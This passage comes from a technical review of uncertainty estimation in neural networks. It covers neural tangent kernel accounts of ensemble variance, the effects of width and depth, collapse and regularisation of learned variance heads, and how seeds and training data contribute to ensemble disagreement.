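| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation of untrained outputs | Variance remaining, last layer trained | Variance remaining, all layers trained |
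|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

ReLU outputs are never negative, so even unrelated inputs produce hidden activations that partly overlap. Training a deep ReLU network at one point therefore affects its predictions almost everywhere. Tanh is an odd function ($\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$), so its positive and negative outputs cancel on average. For unrelated inputs, the correlation therefore stays at 0 and the remaining fraction at 1 at any depth.

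A sigmoid's outputs are all positive and centred on one half, which makes the overlap much larger. With one hidden layer whose inputs have variance 1, and only the last layer training, about 0.27 of the variance remains. This fits Klein's result that the sigmoid gave the worst detection on Two Half Moons. Klein sampled from Bayesian networks instead of training an ensemble, but in very wide networks exact Bayesian inference gives the same variance as training only the last layer. The example doesn't explain the rest of Klein's ranking, because it leaves more variance with tanh than with ReLU, while ReLU was the better detector in Klein's test. The AUROC measures how the variance differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a single test point gives little information about that difference.

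The kernels also make it possible to change the spread without touching the mean prediction. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, add a different random, untrainable function to each member of an ensemble. In the infinite-width limit, the average prediction is exactly what it was before, but the variance becomes

$$\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\Theta(X,x),$$

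which is never smaller than that of a standard ensemble. In the example with three ReLU layers, it is about five times as large. Accuracy therefore can't show which of the two spreads is right. He and colleagues made the change because it gives the ensemble a Bayesian interpretation, which a standard ensemble lacks even at infinite width.

The modified ensemble had mixed results in their tests. On handwritten digits, it made about 0.2% more errors. On a mixture of digits and unfamiliar images of letters, its error among predictions with at least 60% confidence was over 15% lower than the other ensembles' error. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, there was no clear difference.

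### Two sources of disagreement in finite networks

At finite width, $\Theta$ also varies between seeds, so ensemble members differ in how they generalise from the same corrections as well as in their initial functions. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) splits the variance into a part from the initial functions, a part from the gradients that make up $\Theta$, an interaction between them and a covariance term. As the width grows, the part from the initial functions approaches the formula above, and the others shrink in proportion to 1/width.

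The parts of the ensemble variance respond to different features of the input. Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 small ReLU networks on points arranged in a star. The variance from the initial functions changed with distance from the training data, while the variance from the gradients changed with the angle. The variance from the gradients also depends on the outcomes $Y$, so the outcomes do affect the spread of finite ensembles.

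The researchers then built ensembles with only one source of variation. They subtracted each network's initial function to leave only the variation in gradients. To keep only the variation in initial functions, they gave all members the same starting weights and added a different random function to each. These are the results for ensembles of ten small convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

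| Source of variation | Variance | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (standard ensemble) | 0.442 | 39.7% | 0.516 | 0.789 |
| Initial functions only | 1.316 | 30.5% | 0.509 | 0.758 |
| Gradients only | 0.112 | 37.5% | 0.562 | 0.691 |

The standard ensemble had only a third of the variance of the ensemble with varying initial functions, so initial-function variation and gradient variation must partly cancel each other. Gradient variation helped with house numbers but did worse on LSUN, so neither source was better for detection in general. On the full MNIST dataset, the ensemble with only initial-function variation detected clothing best, with an AUROC of 0.988 against 0.974 for the standard ensemble, and was also more accurate.

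Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger network, a Wide ResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10, where their assumptions may not hold. Keeping only the gradient variation improved detection on most unfamiliar datasets at similar accuracy. However, they used a lenient threshold, counting differences with $p<0.2$ as improvements.

### Does a wide network average over its own parts?

Kirsch attributes the decrease in spread with width to implicit ensembling. Each layer of a network adds up contributions from many units, much as an ensemble averages many predictions. If a wide network is already an average of many different sub-networks, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members will agree.

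The argument for explicit ensembles rests on the chain rule for mutual information. Suppose that a collection of networks is divided into groups, and each group averages its predictions. Then

$$\underbrace{I(\text{prediction};\text{network})}_{\text{total disagreement}}=\underbrace{I(\text{prediction};\text{group})}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{I(\text{prediction};\text{network}\mid\text{group})}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

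For example, suppose two networks give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. The total disagreement is 0.368 nats. If we group the networks into pairs with one of each kind, both pairs average 0.5, so the disagreement between groups is 0 and all 0.368 nats are within groups. In Kirsch's regrouping experiment, larger groups moved disagreement from between groups to within groups. Kirsch proposes that something similar happens inside a wide network, where the within-group disagreement can't be seen because only the final output is measured.

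This is exactly right for random-feature models, which are networks whose hidden units keep their random initial weights while only the last layer is fitted. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied such models with more hidden units than training points, fitted without regularisation from a starting output of zero. They proved that the average of infinitely many of them equals a single infinitely wide model at every input. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference between one finite model and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were wider, and Dern and colleagues argue that this generally isn't uncertainty in any conventional sense. On this account, the spread should fall as width increases.

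When the hidden layers are also trained, wide networks evidently learn something that narrow ones don't, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, compared single wide networks with ensembles of narrower ones on image and language tasks. If a wide network were only an average of narrow ones, a large enough ensemble of narrow networks should match it, but the ensembles did worse. For narrow networks, averaging over seeds left much more error than it removed, and the gap was wider on harder tasks.

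In one experiment, Kirsch looked for the hidden ensemble directly by taking one digit classifier at 64 times the base width and training masks that select parts of its weight matrices. The masks produced ten sub-networks, trained to differ from one another as much as possible while still fitting the training data. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained full-width networks. But training masks to differ will tend to find differences whether or not the original network was averaging over those sub-networks. The spread of the full-width ensemble had also already shrunk, so matching it doesn't restore the spread of a narrow ensemble. When scored by total entropy, the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting images of clothing than the single network it came from.

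In another experiment, Kirsch used pretrained image classifiers that average information over different regions of an image. Removing the averaging step gives a separate prediction for each region, and the disagreement among these predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. For ResNet models with 49 regions, this estimate was generally better than the original model's entropy for setting aside likely errors, but calibration was worse. Rescaling the models' confidence helped the original model most. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they don't prove that implicit ensembling causes the fall in spread.

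### Do infinitely wide networks all agree?

According to the variance formula, infinitely wide networks of one architecture can still disagree after training, because their initial functions differ even though they share the same kernel $\Theta$. This contradicts Kirsch, who also connects the hypothesis to neural tangent kernel theory but states that such networks all reach the same function from any starting weights. In the infinite-width example with one hidden ReLU layer, 92% of the initial variance remains at the test point after training. Lee and colleagues' networks with 8,192 units per layer disagreed by about as much as the formula predicts.

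Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, also note that a wide trained network depends on its starting weights. To get the mean prediction from a single network instead of an ensemble, they had to remove this dependence by subtracting the network's initial function. Kirsch's statement is correct for networks with this correction, because the only remaining variation comes from the gradients, and it vanishes as width increases.

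It is also correct under a different scaling of the network. The output of a network is a sum over the $N$ units of its last hidden layer. If the terms are independent with variance 1, the sum has variance $N$. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt N$, as in the tangent-kernel limit, gives an initial output with variance 1 at any width. Dividing by $N$, known as mean-field scaling, gives a variance of $1/N$, which approaches zero as the width grows. Developers who use mean-field scaling also adjust the learning rate so that the hidden layers keep learning at any width. Dividing by $N$ averages over the units, so implicit ensembling describes mean-field networks much better than networks in the tangent-kernel limit.

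Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated the variance under mean-field scaling and found that it falls as 1/width throughout training. In networks with one hidden layer, it was also lower when the hidden features changed more during training. They then trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. After the same amount of training, the wider networks disagreed more because they had learned faster, but at equal training accuracy they disagreed less. Whether wider networks disagree more or less can therefore depend on when training stops.

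Vyas and colleagues, who used the same kind of scaling, found that the predictions of sufficiently wide networks of different widths agreed on individual test examples as well as on average. About 128 channels were enough for an easy image dataset, about 512 for ImageNet and about 4,000 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text. These figures are for training on fresh data or with only a few passes over heavily altered images. Repeating the same data many times could increase the differences between widths.

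The learning rates can also change the limit, even if the formula for the output stays the same. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that, in the standard parameterisation, using one learning rate for all weights leaves the first layer untrained at infinite width. With a single hidden layer and no biases, only the last layer then learns, and the remaining variance in the example is 0.90 instead of 0.92. They also show that a penalty on moving away from the starting weights keeps training from reducing the errors to zero, so some of the initial disagreement remains even at the training inputs.

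Kirsch's width experiment on MNIST suggests that the variance of an ordinary ensemble behaves more like a shrinking part added to a constant one, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition, than like 1/width. For small disagreements, mutual information is roughly proportional to variance. If the variance fell as 1/width, mutual information should therefore have fallen by a factor of about 16 between the equally accurate ×4 and ×64 networks. It fell by a factor of only 2.2, and had nearly levelled off among the widest networks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the formula assumes squared error and Kirsch trained classifiers. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation can become much worse late in training with the usual classification loss.

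### Why more depth can raise or lower the spread

In the ReLU example, the variance at the test point falls with depth, but Antorán and colleagues found that ensemble spread grew with depth on one-dimensional data. Both can be true in at least three ways.

The example gives the *fraction* of the initial variance that remains, but the initial variance can also change with depth. In a ReLU network, the initial variance stays the same at every depth only if $\sigma_w^2=2$. With $\sigma_w^2=3$, each hidden layer multiplies it by 1.5, so going from one hidden layer to three multiplies it by 2.25. If only the last layer trains, the remaining fraction falls from 0.90 to 0.63, but the variance at the test point still rises by a factor of about 1.6.

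Two architectures can also rank in opposite orders at different test points. If the test point lies only 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) from the training point and all layers train, the remaining fraction rises with depth, from 0.0100 with one hidden layer to 0.0105 with two and 0.0115 with three. In deeper networks, $\Theta$ drops off more steeply around the training point, so a correction there carries over less to nearby points.

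Bordelon and Pehlevan show that in finite-width networks, random variation in the kernels accumulates from layer to layer, which could make deeper networks of the same width disagree more. The fixed-kernel approximation is also less accurate for deeper networks. In Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements on 500 digits, training changed $\Theta$ by 22% in networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and by 35% in networks with two. With 4,096 units per layer, the changes were 4% and 7%.

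We can't tell from the theory which of these effects produced Antorán and colleagues' result. An experiment to find out would have to vary the depth while holding the variance of the untrained networks' outputs fixed, repeat the comparison at several widths, and record the spread separately near the data and far from it.

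## Why does a learned variance output depend on capacity and regularisation?

A variance head learns from the gaps between the observed outcomes and the predicted means, unlike the spread of a very wide ensemble, which doesn't depend on the outcomes. Those gaps depend on how closely the network fits its training data, and a network with enough capacity can shrink them to zero. The Gaussian loss then has no minimum, so the variance predicted for a student depends on whatever stops it from shrinking towards zero, such as regularisation, early stopping or a numerical floor.

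### How the loss collapses

For one training example with residual $r=y-\mu(x)$, the Gaussian loss is lowest at $\sigma^2=r^2$, where it equals $\log|r|+\frac{1}{2}$.

| Residual | Best standard deviation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.41 |

Each tenfold reduction in the residual lowers the loss by 2.30, without limit. The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is $(\sigma^2-r^2)/(2\sigma^4)$. When the residual reaches zero, this becomes $1/(2\sigma^2)$, so gradient descent keeps lowering the variance, and the gradient grows as the variance shrinks. Some developers therefore set a minimum variance. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) used $10^{-6}$. With that minimum, an exactly fitted example ends up with a standard deviation of 0.001,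 whatever the true noise.

A single example that the mean fits exactly can send the total loss to minus infinity, if the variance output can shrink towards zero at that input without changing much elsewhere. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that regularising the mean doesn't prevent this. Even a model that predicts 70 for every student exactly fits a student who scored 70.

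The collapse happens because each input has only one observed outcome. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, show that the collapse disappears if the loss is averaged over all the outcomes that could occur at an input. If those outcomes have variance $v$ and the predicted mean is correct, the average loss is $\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2+v/(2\sigma^2)$, which is smallest when the predicted variance $\sigma^2$ equals $v$.

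*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with variance heads to predict ten molecular properties in QM9, a dataset of small molecules. For one of these, the energy of the highest occupied orbital, training with the ordinary Gaussian loss gave a test NLL of 281. An NLL that high requires a root-mean-square error of more than 20 predicted standard deviations. Multiplying all the variances by one constant, fitted on held-out molecules, reduced the NLL to −1.94.

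The same correction made little difference on two tabular datasets. On California house prices, for example, the NLL fell from 0.68 to 0.55. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training on these datasets stopped before the networks could fit every example exactly.

Multiplying the variances by a constant can't change which inputs have the highest variance. For most of the molecular properties, the collapsed networks still predicted larger variances where the errors were larger. But for four closely related energies, the variances were nearly constant, so rescaling couldn't recover differences between molecules.

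### A flat mean and too much noise

In the opposite failure, the mean stays flat and the variance output accounts for real structure as if it were noise. This happens because the gradient for the mean has size $|r|/\sigma^2$, so a large variance slows learning at that input. If the variance has already adapted to the residual, so that $\sigma^2=r^2$, the gradient has size $1/|r|$, and the worst-fitted examples have the least influence on the mean. For example, a residual of 0.1 gives a gradient of size 10, while a residual of 1 gives a gradient of size 1.

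Sluijterman and colleagues reproduced an example from Seitzer and colleagues. They drew 1,000 points from a sine wave with ten full periods and very little noise. A network that learned mean and variance together failed to fit the wave and predicted large noise instead, and longer training didn't help. A similar network trained on squared error fit the wave well.

They also give a simple example in which the result depends on the starting point. Half of the data come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other half from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each half but only one mean. The loss has two local minima. Near a mean of 2, the fitted variance is small for the first half and large for the second, and the average loss is about 0.70. Near a mean of 5, the variances are reversed and the average loss is about −0.10.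 Training that starts near 2 can settle there although the other solution is better, so two seeds could give the same person opposite uncertainty estimates.

A warm-up prevented the failure on the sine wave. During this first phase of training, the variance stays fixed and the network learns only the mean, so every residual has equal weight in the loss. Nix and Weigend recommended this in 1994, when they introduced networks that predict both a mean and a variance.

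Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not see the flat-mean failure, even without a warm-up. They trained until the mean predictions stopped improving, and suspect that other researchers stopped too early because they monitored validation NLL, which gets worse as the variances collapse. Stopping too early may explain some reported failures, but not the one on the sine wave, where extra training made no difference.

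### Two changes to the loss

Other researchers have changed the loss itself. The β-NLL of Seitzer and colleagues (2022) multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own variance:

$$\big\lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}(x)\big\rfloor\left[\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{\big(y-\mu(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right].$$

The half-brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing the factor. With $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary loss. With $\beta=1$ the factor cancels the variance in the mean's gradient, so the mean is trained as it would be with squared error. Seitzer and colleagues suggest $\beta=0.5$.

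Faithful heteroscedastic regression, from Stirn and colleagues (2023), separates the two tasks completely:

$$\frac{\big(y-\mu(x)\big)^2}{2}+\frac{\log\sigma^2(x)}{2}+\frac{\big(y-\lfloor\mu(x)\rfloor\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

The first term trains the mean, and the other two train the variance around that mean without changing it. The variance head takes the network's internal features as input but doesn't affect them, so the predicted mean is the same as it would be without the variance head.

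If each standard deviation already equals the residual, the losses pull on the mean as follows:

| Loss | Pull at a residual of 0.1 | Pull at a residual of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL | 10 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Faithful | 0.1 | 1 |

β-NLL and the faithful loss both protect the mean, but neither stops the variance from collapsing once the residuals vanish. Under β-NLL, the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ for an exactly fitted example is $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^{2\beta-2}$, which is positive, so training still lowers the variance. In Jordahn and colleagues' test on orbital energy, the NLL before rescaling was 62 with β-NLL and 164 with the faithful loss.

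The faithful loss has a further problem, because features that are good for predicting the mean may contain little information about the noise. Suppose that students' expected scores depend only on how many hours they study, and that the spread of their scores depends only on whether they have an evening job. A network trained to predict the mean can discard the evening job in its early layers, and a variance head on the last layer then can't tell the two groups apart. Jordahn and colleagues found signs of this. For a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero, the faithful loss had an NLL of −2.32 after rescaling, worse than the −2.85 from giving every molecule the same variance. The ordinary loss reached −2.93. (*FairlyUncertain* compares the consistency of all three losses.)

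### The phase diagram

Wong-Toi and colleagues mapped how the two failures depend on regularisation. They used one network for the mean, with weights $\theta$, and another for the precision $\Lambda=1/\sigma^2$, with weights $\phi$. With $L$ for the average Gaussian loss, they minimised

$$\rho\,L+(1-\rho)\Big[\gamma\,\|\theta\|^2+(1-\gamma)\,\|\phi\|^2\Big].$$

Both $\rho$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. A higher $\rho$ puts more emphasis on fitting the data and less on penalising large weights. $\gamma$ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean network. Dividing the loss by $\rho$ gives the two penalty strengths in the usual form, $\gamma(1-\rho)/\rho$ for the mean and $(1-\gamma)(1-\rho)/\rho$ for the precision.

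The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units across a grid of settings, six times each. They describe five regions, here with the names from the 2025 version:

| Region | Regularisation | Predicted mean | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_\Lambda$ | So strong that the data hardly count | Constant | Constant |
| $U_\mu$ | Weaker, but mostly on the mean | Flat | Adapts to the remaining errors |
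| $O_\Lambda$ | Enough on the mean, almost none on the precision | Misses many outcomes | Matches each miss individually |
| $O_\mu$ | Very weak overall, or almost none on the mean | Passes through nearly every outcome | Close to zero |
| $S$ | A narrow range in between | Follows the main trend | Follows the noise |

In $O_\Lambda$, the model predicts a standard deviation of about 1 for a student whose score happened to fall 1 point from the predicted mean, and about 20 for a classmate whose score fell 20 points from it, even if their scores are equally noisy. In $O_\mu$, it predicts a standard deviation of nearly zero for both.

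The boundary between $U_\mu$ and $O_\mu$ is sharp when measured by how much the predicted mean varies across inputs, so a small change in regularisation can turn a model that treats most of the variation as noise into one that predicts almost no noise. The change is more gradual when measured by prediction error, and region $S$ becomes visible. The diagram had the same general shape on simulated data and on four datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of small prediction problems. But the boundaries were in different places, so a setting that works for one dataset may fall in the wrong region for another.

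Wong-Toi and colleagues also found that, for some settings, some runs at the same setting overfitted while others underfitted. Every run used the whole dataset at each step, and the runs differed only in their initial weights. The learned functions varied most in the overfitting regions. In $O_\mu$, the functions varied between runs but the prediction errors hardly did, so comparing test errors wouldn't have revealed this variation.

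### What the theory proves

To find out which effects depend on the network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised their roughness. Their roughness measure is a continuous version of the Dirichlet energy in Vieira and colleagues' bound. Numerical solutions of this simplified problem reproduced the main regions of the diagram. Repeated runs converged to nearly the same solution, which suggests that the variation between seeds comes from training actual networks.

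Without any penalty, the problem has no solution. A minimum would have to satisfy $\Lambda r=0$ for the mean and $r^2=1/\Lambda$ for the precision. These conditions contradict each other, because the first implies $\Lambda r^2=0$ and the second implies $\Lambda r^2=1$.

With penalties, the smoothing of the mean at each input is proportional to $\gamma(1-\rho)/\big(\rho\,p(x)\big)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of the data. Regularisation therefore has the most effect where data is scarcest. For example, if one kind of student is ten times rarer than another, the mean for the rarer kind is smoothed ten times as much.

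Wong-Toi and colleagues also prove that the loss has no lower bound if only one of the two functions is regularised. Let the mean equal the outcome everywhere, and let the precision be the same constant $C$ at every input. All residuals are zero and a constant has no roughness, so the total is

$$-\frac{\rho}{2}\log C+\text{the roughness penalty on the mean}.$$

The penalty doesn't depend on $C$, so the total falls without limit as $C$ grows. They conclude that both functions need regularisation.

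The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that regularising both functions is enough. The same construction works when both penalties are positive, because a constant precision has no roughness penalty. The theorem that a solution exists under two-sided regularisation assumes an upper limit on the precision, and that limit alone gives the loss a lower bound. Actual networks differ from the theory because a very high precision requires large weights or a large bias in the precision network, which the penalty on squared weights discourages if it includes the output bias.

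### Searching along one line

According to the theory, the line $\rho=1-\gamma$ should always pass through region $S$, so Wong-Toi and colleagues search along it instead of trying every combination of $\rho$ and $\gamma$. With 20 values of each parameter, this reduces the search from 400 models to 20. On this line, the penalty strengths are $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ for the mean and $\gamma$ for the precision. At $\gamma=0.1$ they are 0.011 and 0.1, so the precision gets nine times as much regularisation as the mean.

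The 2025 paper compares this search with β-NLL and with ensembles of six networks trained on the ordinary loss. The benchmarks include the UCI datasets and ClimSim, a large set of climate simulations. The ClimSim models train on ten million examples to predict one quantity, direct visible sunlight. Each cell below gives the results in the order diagonal search / β-NLL / ensemble, and lower is better. The error of the standard deviation is the mean squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute residual.

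| Dataset | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the standard deviation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.11 / 0.55 / 2.25 | 0.30 / 1.09 / 130,000 | 0.247 / 0.255 / 0.066 |
| Housing | 1.22 / 0.32 / 155 | 0.76 / 0.88 / 219 | 0.065 / 0.263 / 0.133 |
| Power | 0.035 / 0.101 / 0.018 | 0.034 / 0.308 / 0.009 | 0.223 / 0.237 / 0.029 |
| Yacht | 0.008 / 0.014 / 6.27 | 0.008 / 1.33 / 8.06 | 0.304 / 0.288 / 0.046 |
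| ClimSim | 0.29 / 0.38 / 1.01 | 0.12 / 0.32 / 4.6 billion | 0.150 / 0.301 / 0.192 |

The diagonal search did best on ClimSim, where it came first on all three measures. It also avoided the very large errors that the ensembles made on several datasets. On Housing, however, its mean error was 1.22. The outcomes there have a variance of about 1, so always predicting the average would have done about as well.

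The results for Power and Yacht suggest that the selected models may have collapsed. A model that always predicts a standard deviation of zero has the same error in both of the first two columns, and the two errors are nearly equal for these models. On simulated sine data, they are identical to four decimal places. The selection rule could explain this, because Wong-Toi and colleagues chose settings by their errors on the training data, where a fully collapsed model scores zero on both measures. The ensembles were much better calibrated on Concrete, Power and Yacht. Searching along one line may still be a good idea, but the point on it should be chosen using held-out data and a measure that penalises overconfidence.

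The comparison with β-NLL is also fragile. The β-NLL baseline had a mean error of about 850 on Housing in the 2023 version of the work, but 0.32 in the 2025 version.

### Separate penalties for mean and variance

Sluijterman and colleagues reached similar advice about regularisation from a simpler argument. How much regularisation a function needs depends on how much it varies, and the mean and the variance may vary by very different amounts, so they may need different penalties. They show that in a linear model, the best penalty is inversely proportional to the average squared coefficient. If the noise is the same for every observation, the coefficients of the log-variance are zero and its best penalty is infinite, whatever the mean looks like. Yet many implementations output the mean and variance from one shared network, which makes it difficult to penalise them separately.

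Regularising the variance changed the learned mean as well as the noise estimate in a demonstration on a quadratic curve whose noise grew towards the edges. All four networks had the same penalty on the mean, and none had a warm-up. With a strong penalty on the variance, the network learned a constant noise level. With a weaker one, it learned both the curve and the noise correctly. With a still weaker one, it raised the variance on one side instead of following the curve, and with no penalty it didn't learn the curve at all.

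They then compared training methods on seven UCI datasets, choosing the penalties by cross-validation. These are the typical prediction errors on four of them:

| Dataset | No warm-up, equal penalties | No warm-up, separate penalties | Warm-up, equal penalties | Warm-up, separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 8.87 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Energy | 2.20 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Concrete | 6.41 | 6.57 | 5.93 | 5.83 |
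| Boston Housing | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.84 | 3.84 |

Warm-up made a larger difference than separate penalties on Yacht, but a smaller one on Energy. Without warm-up, separate penalties raised the average log-likelihood on Energy from −1.25 to −0.69. On Boston Housing, cross-validation often picked the same penalty for the mean and the variance, so separating them changed nothing. Separate penalties were never significantly worse than a shared one. Whether the mean stayed fixed or kept learning after warm-up made no clear difference.

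Sluijterman and colleagues found that the best penalty on the variance was usually similar to the penalty on the mean or about ten times as large, and never smaller. They therefore recommend a factor of ten when there is no time for a search. This is close to the factor of nine on Wong-Toi and colleagues' line at $\gamma=0.1$.

### Fitting the variance afterwards

To avoid the collapse, Jordahn and colleagues first train a network to predict the mean using squared error and freeze it. They then fit the variance on held-out examples, where the residuals are as large as they would be on new data.

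To keep information that the last layer may have lost, they fit one linear variance head to each of several layers and average the resulting Gaussian distributions. For layer $l$ with features $z^l(x)$, the variance is

$$\sigma_l^2(x)=\text{softplus}\big(w_l^{\top}z^l(x)\big),$$

where softplus is a smooth function that keeps the result positive. All the heads share the same predicted mean, so accuracy stays the same.

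The method had the lowest NLL on ten of 13 prediction targets, which were the ten molecular properties, age from photographs, house prices and the release years of songs. Some margins were tiny, but the competing methods had the benefit of rescaling on the same held-out data. For internal energy at absolute zero, the method's NLL was −3.46, against −2.98 for the best competitor. β-NLL did better on house prices, with 0.43 against 0.52.

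A better NLL didn't always come with better detection of unfamiliar molecules. When the models predicted the same internal energy, the new method's variances separated familiar from unfamiliar molecules with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary loss. When they predicted the gap between two orbital energies, the new method reached 0.89 and the ordinary loss 0.70.

Held-out data prevent the residuals from vanishing, but a flexible variance model can still memorise them one by one, as in region $O_\Lambda$. How badly this goes depends on weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights during training. Jordahn and colleagues compared linear heads with a small neural network that had one hidden layer. These are the test NLLs for internal energy at absolute zero, where 0.01 is the default weight decay:

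| Variance model | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads, one per layer, averaged | −3.47 | −3.46 | −3.39 | −2.73 | −0.42 |
| One linear head on all layers | −3.25 | −3.22 | −3.11 | −2.75 | −2.51 |
| Small network on all layers | 6.32 | 5.64 | 3.97 | −1.72 | −1.64 |

At the default setting, the small network's NLL was 9.1 higher than that of the averaged linear heads. In a typical case, it therefore gave the observed energy a probability density about 9,000 times lower, although both predicted the same mean. Increasing weight decay a hundredfold removed most of the difference, but the small network's results then varied widely between seeds.

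The extra capacity can also help. A small network with well-chosen weight decay, applied only to the last layer, matched the best linear head on an intermediate layer for ten of the 13 targets. In those cases the last layer still contained the information about the noise, but in a form a linear head couldn't use.

Linear heads can also fail, depending on which layers they use. For the gap between orbital energies, a linear head on the last layer had an average NLL of 38.2 at the default weight decay, with a standard error of 39.4. With only three seeds, a standard error that large means that one run failed badly while the others were fine. On UMA, a large pretrained chemistry model, a single linear head on all layers had an average NLL of 2.07, worse than the 0.29 from a constant variance, while averaging separate heads gave −1.36. Linear heads therefore work at their default setting on well-chosen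 intermediate layers and when averaged over layers, but not in every case.

### When should the size of the variance network matter?

*Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yi and Bessa, 2026) also learns the mean first, but it uses a full neural network for the variance and fits it to residuals from the training data. The variance network predicts the distribution of the squared residual, which is a Gamma distribution when the noise is Gaussian. Yi and Bessa then train a Bayesian neural network with the variance held fixed, to improve the mean and estimate the epistemic uncertainty. The variance fitting and the Bayesian training can be repeated.

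A Gamma distribution has a shape $\alpha$ and a rate $\lambda$, and the stated variance is its mean, $\alpha/\lambda$. For Gaussian noise the shape should be $\frac{1}{2}$. Fixing it at that value would give the Gaussian loss with a frozen mean, up to terms that don't affect training. Yi and Bessa let the network learn both parameters, which removes the high powers of the variance from the gradients and should make training more stable.

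The network can still lower its loss by memorising the training residuals. If a flexible network matches $\alpha/\lambda$ to one squared residual and keeps increasing $\alpha$, the distribution narrows around that value and the loss again falls without limit. The predicted variance equals the squared residual instead of going to zero, because the mean is frozen. But if the first network has already fitted the training outcomes exactly, the squared residuals are zero. Yi and Bessa assume that the mean approaches the true function as the amount of data grows, which rules this out in the limit but not for a particular network on a finite dataset.

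Both methods freeze the mean while they fit the variance, so joint training can't explain why Jordahn and colleagues' small networks failed. Those networks had access to features from every layer of a large model and trained for 500 passes over 10,000 held-out molecules without early stopping, so they had the capacity and time to memorise individual residuals. A variance network's size should matter much less when the penalty or stopping rule prevents memorisation, because extra units then have little effect on the fitted function. The measured effect of network size could therefore range from almost none at a well-tuned weight decay to very large at a weak default.

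## Which other training choices matter, and does averaging over them help?

The estimates can also depend on the training sample, learning rate, weight decay, stopping time and any pretrained network the members start from. Some developers tune such choices for the ensemble as a whole, or let them vary between members.

### Seeds and training data

Jain and Bates, who attributed most of the epistemic uncertainty to the seed, calculated its share as follows. Let $p(D,s)$ be the class probabilities that a network gives for one input after training on dataset $D$ with seed $s$. The mutual information splits into

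$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D}\mathbb{E}_{s}\,p\big)-\mathbb{E}_{D}H\big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\,p\big)}_{\text{data part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[H\big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\,p\big)-\mathbb{E}_{s}H(p)\Big]}_{\text{seed part}}.$$

The seed part is the average disagreement within ordinary ensembles, each trained on one version of the data. The data part is the disagreement between those ensembles' averaged predictions.

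Jain and Bates created different versions of the data with a bootstrap that gives every training example a random weight, whereas the usual bootstrap draws examples with replacement and so leaves many out. They trained one ensemble of ten networks on the original data and one on each of ten reweighted versions, 110 networks in all. For ImageNet they used four instead of ten. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs.

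| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation, ordinary ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (900 training images) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

By these figures, an ordinary ensemble misses the data part, which is 17% to 35% of the total.

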